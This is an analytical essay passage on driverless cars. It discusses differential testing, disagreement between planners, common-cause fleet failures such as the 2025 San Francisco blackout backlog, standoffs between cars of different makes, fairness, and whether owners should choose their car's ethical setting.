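Disagreement between systems can be useful even if no vote could settle it. Differential testing compares several programs on the same input to look for differences, and researchers have used it to find faults in driving networks without knowing the correct output.

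Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) built a tool called DeepXplore and tested it on three neural networks, all variants of one Nvidia design, that set a steering angle from a camera image. The tool altered images, for example by changing the lighting, until the networks steered in different directions. In one case, a network steered left on the original image of a road but right, towards a guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

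DeepXplore is evidence that disagreement reveals faults, such as steering into a guardrail. Nobody defends that behavior, so it is only indirect evidence that disagreement could reveal ethical difficulty. Geisslinger's experiments provide more direct evidence, because planners that differed only in their principles took very different paths in some scenarios. But Geisslinger did not check whether people found those scenarios difficult.

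A tester who wants to use disagreement in this way has to separate its possible causes by controlling what each planner receives:

| List of objects | Planners' principles | Likely source of a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Different | The same | Perception |
| The same | Different | Values |
| The same | The same | A software fault or random variation |

False alarms would be common. Suppose one situation in 10,000 is ethically difficult, and that planners disagree in 90% of those situations and in 1% of all others. In a million situations, they would disagree in 90 of the 100 difficult ones and in 9,999 ordinary ones. A test team could find those 90 dilemmas by reviewing about 10,000 recordings instead of a million. But a car that reacted to every disagreement on the road would react to about 111 false alarms for each real dilemma.

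The detector would also miss some difficult situations. If no planner represents a police officer's authority, they will all treat the officer waving the car on as an ordinary cyclist and may all agree on what to do. Planners with the same penalty for delay may also agree on passing the van at 50 km/h. Disagreements between planners can therefore add situations to a list of difficult ones, but a situation may still be difficult when all the planners agree.

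### Too late to vote, and no neutral stop

The car also needs time to act on a disagreement. If a vote delayed the brakes by 0.1 s in the parked-van example, the car would travel 1.4 m further before slowing and hit the child at about 33 km/h instead of 29. A remote assistant couldn't help, because there wouldn't be time to read the question.

The car could brake at once and let the planners vote while it slows. This seems the best arrangement for the final 15 m, but it partly settles the dispute in favour of staying in the lane, because a car that is already braking as hard as it can has little tyre grip left for steering.

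The car has much more time during the approach. At 50 km/h, a van 100 m ahead is more than seven seconds away, so a vote lasting a fifth of a second uses very little of that time. If the planners disagree about whether 50 km/h is acceptable, the car can slow down before anyone is in immediate danger.

Slowing down in this case differs from stopping. A car that stops in a traffic lane may block someone who urgently needs the road, even if it hits no one. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another delayed a public transport vehicle by 41 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

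A better fallback depends on what the systems disagree about. If they disagree about the approach speed, the car can choose a lower one. If one detector reports a child and another doesn't, the car can slow down and leave more room until its view improves. If the child is already in view and the planners disagree about steering, the car should keep braking. Each of these defaults favours somebody, so the specification has to state and justify each one.

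### Ten systems in a fleet of 10,000 cars

Designers don't need to combine the answers across a fleet. Suppose 10,000 cars meet the same new situation on one day, such as a city full of dark traffic lights. Each driving system has a 1% chance of mishandling it, and if it does, every car that uses that system fails.

If all the cars use one system, the expected number of failures is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. If ten systems run 1,000 cars each, it is 10 × 0.01 × 1,000, which is also 100. Diversity changes how the failures cluster:

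| | One system | Ten independent systems | Ten systems that find the same situations hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that some cars fail | 1% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Chance that at least half fail | 1% | 1 in 41 million | 1.2% |
| Chance that all fail | 1% | 1 in 10²⁰ | 1 in 51,000 |

With ten independent systems, the chance that all of them fail is 0.01¹⁰, and the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. The city has small failures much more often but will almost certainly never lose the whole fleet at once.

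The last column shows the results if failures are not independent. The assumption is that 2% of new situations are hard, and that each system has a 50% chance of failing in a hard situation and never fails otherwise, so it still fails 1% of the time overall. A total failure remains very unlikely, but the chance of losing at least half the fleet is slightly higher than with one system. Having systems from ten companies is therefore not enough to protect a city from a large failure.

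Whether the change is worth having depends on how the harm adds up. If each failure injures one person, the expected number of injuries is the same in every column. But disruption from blocked roads can grow faster than the number of stopped cars, because drivers can get round a few stopped cars but not hundreds. If it grew with the square of that number, ten independent systems would cause on average about a ninth as much disruption as one system, and ten systems that tended to fail in the same situations would cause a little over half as much.

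A mixed fleet also learns more slowly. In the imaginary city with 20 kinds of rare situation, a single system would meet each kind about ten times in 20 million km. If ten systems shared that distance equally, each would meet a given kind once on average and would miss more than a third of the kinds. The companies could pool their recordings, but their systems would then share more training data and be more likely to fail together.

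### The night the traffic lights went out

The San Francisco power cut shows how one rule can stop many cars. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they should proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

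Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with California's utilities regulator that a car waits until an assistant answers. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. But Waymo reported that only 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Those cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, so SFCTA's figure seems to count stops instead of cars. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals, about 4% of the stops.

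Some stops had causes other than the backlog. Waymo also mentions congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour, and the SFMTA filing describes a Waymo car blocking firefighters at the burning substation at about 2:20 pm, well before the surge in requests. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and warns that its staff had little time to record them.

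The backlog was an unusual common-cause failure because the shared component was a group of people. Suppose 20 assistants each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can handle 40 a minute. If cars send 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes seven and a half minutes to reach an assistant. These numbers are invented because, SFCTA reports, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars. But they show how a sensible precaution can block a street when cars send slightly more requests than assistants can handle.

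A second detection system in each car would not have shortened the queue. It might have lengthened the queue if the cars had called an assistant whenever the two systems disagreed. A fleet from several companies would have helped only if their cars had followed different rules for crossing dark junctions or relied on separate staff with spare capacity.

There is very little evidence on how another make of car would have performed. At a hearing recorded in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Prehearing Conference* (2026), Tesla's representative reported that the company's rides had not been interrupted, but those cars had human drivers. The lawyer for Zoox, which was testing its own vehicles, was not ready to answer.

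Waymo's response shows an advantage of having one system. The company added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals and a way to mark a region as blacked out, and it sent updates to the whole fleet. If ten companies had each run their own system, each would have had to learn the same lesson.

### Other stoppages

A simpler example occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis run by Baidu's Apollo Go stopped in the road. Police attributed this to a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Gioino (2026) reports that the cars froze at the same time and that some passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Without a fuller explanation, we cannot know whether different driving software would have kept some cars moving, or whether the fault lay in a network or server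 that different systems might also have shared.

When every car runs the same system, a single decision can also stop the whole service. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that three Waymo cars entered the same closed construction area on Highway 101 in one of the incidents that led to California's freeway ban. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five American areas where it had used them, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Stopping was reasonable, since the same software was presumably driving the cars elsewhere. In a mixed fleet, cars of other makes could have kept using the freeways.

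Different software may not help much when the situation itself is hard. *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) describes dozens of cars stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, some of which ran out of power. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service in the city in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. Any electric taxi can run out of power in a long enough traffic jam, and deep water is difficult for any make of car. These incidents resemble the last column of the fleet table more than the column for independent systems.

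### After you

Cars with different rules also have to share the road. In October 2026, pedestrians filmed a standoff between a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab. *First Robotaxi Triell* (Herger, 2026) presents it as the first between three makes. One video doesn't show how often such standoffs happen or whether differences in software caused this one.

Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, use two terms from computer science that help explain standoffs. Safety means that something bad never happens, such as a crash at a junction. Liveness means that something good eventually happens, such as every car getting across. Three cars that each wait for the others have safety but not liveness.

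Identical cars can get stuck too. If two cars with the same software both wait two seconds, start together, detect each other and stop, they may repeat this indefinitely. According to a commentary on the San Francisco power cut from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others. To clear them, someone might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if the software and the remote staff treat each car as independent.

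A little randomness can break the tie. If two cars each pick one of four waiting times at random, they pick the same one a quarter of the time, and the chance that they match three times in a row is one in 64. The cars behave differently but follow the same rule, which seems better than each company inventing its own.

Differences can be dangerous at higher speeds. The RSS formula gives a following distance of 11 m at 50 km/h if the car behind can brake at 7 m/s² and assumes that the car in front may brake at up to 8 m/s². A company that assumed nobody brakes harder than 6 m/s² would leave only 7 m. If the car in front were another make and braked at 8 m/s², the following car could hit it even though each had obeyed its own company's rules.

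Menon and Alexander warn that systems built around different ethical imperatives may not be able to coexist. Suppose the child steps out from behind the van as another driverless car approaches in the opposite lane. If the first car swerves to save the child and the oncoming car moves towards its own kerb to make room, everyone may escape. If the first car swerves but the oncoming car's rule is to stay in its lane, they crash. If the oncoming car moves over but the first car only brakes, the move may endanger people near that kerb for no benefit. Each rule is defensible alone, but whether it protects anyone depends on the other car's rule.

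Uniform behaviour can also cause problems. Menon and Alexander mention traffic jams that could form because every driverless car chooses the same route. It therefore makes sense to standardize the behaviour that other road users rely on, such as who goes first and how hard a car may brake, and to leave more freedom in detection software and choice of route. A mixed fleet still wouldn't be entirely predictable, since a pedestrian who has learned how early one make slows at a crossing might misjudge another.

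### Different cars, different treatment

Unlike diversity of cameras, diversity of values raises a question of fairness. In the earlier example, whether the car hit the child depended on whether the minimum distance from the cyclist was 0.8 m or 1 m. If two companies choose different limits, whether the child is hit depends on which company's car comes along.

A pluralist might accept a mixed fleet because it avoids imposing one answer on every street when reasonable people disagree. Human drivers already differ in how much room they leave, and nobody expects a pedestrian to meet the same driver every time. The philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora argue for recognizing a range of values in the design of driverless cars and for judging both the individual car and the whole traffic system, according to the University of Twente's *UT philosophers Adam Henschke and Chirag Arora publish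 new article*.

A mixed fleet is harder to defend if the cars people meet depend on where they live. If chance determined which make each person met, the mix would work like a lottery, which many people consider fair when claims are equal. But one company may serve the centre of a city and another its suburbs, in which case cyclists in one district would always meet the cars that leave less room. A dispute also does not make every position in it acceptable. A regulator could allow companies to choose between leaving 1 m and 1.2 m beside a cyclist while forbidding 0.5 m, and could forbid all of them to consider a pedestrian's gender.

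### Should owners choose?

The most extreme form of diversity would let every owner choose the car's ethical setting. *The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, proposes a control with an altruistic setting that favours people outside the car, an egoistic one that favours its passengers, and an impartial one that gives both groups equal importance. The choice, and much of the responsibility for it, would pass from the manufacturer to the person using the car. This answers Millar's worry that, in the tunnel case, an engineer makes a life-or-death decision on the passenger's behalf.

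Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for the same setting in every car in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* (2017). They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that is worse for everyone. Suppose an owner's yearly risk of death, in chances per million, depends on the settings like this:

| Owner's setting | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else egoistic |
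|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 4 | 7 |
| Egoistic | 3 | 6 |

The owner is safer with the egoistic setting whatever the others choose. If everyone reasons this way, each person's risk is 6, but it would be 4 if everyone were impartial. Gogoll and Müller conclude that a mandatory setting that minimizes harm would be in everyone's interest, including that of people who would have chosen the egoistic setting.

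The argument depends on owners choosing selfishly. Surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues suggest many would, since people preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. Krügel and Uhl found that people were less selfish when distributing risk than when choosing victims, so the dilemma may be milder in ordinary traffic. The argument also depends on the egoistic setting shifting danger to others. Geisslinger's simulations give some support for this, as the selfish planner caused more than twice as much harm to vulnerable road users as the combined one.

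Contissa and colleagues are right that people may take risks with their own lives, but as Gogoll and Müller point out, this doesn't entitle them to put more risk on others. A compromise would be to let owners depart from the impartial setting only by choosing less protection for themselves. The EU's 2022 regulation already moves toward this by forbidding cars to put the people inside ahead of those outside. But an owner who chose less protection would also be choosing it for any children in the car, and the rider in a driverless taxi is usually not its owner.

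A knob of this kind would make little difference in the parked van case. The passenger is in much less danger than the child or the cyclist, and the car has to divide the risk between two people outside it. The owner has no better claim than the engineer to decide between them.
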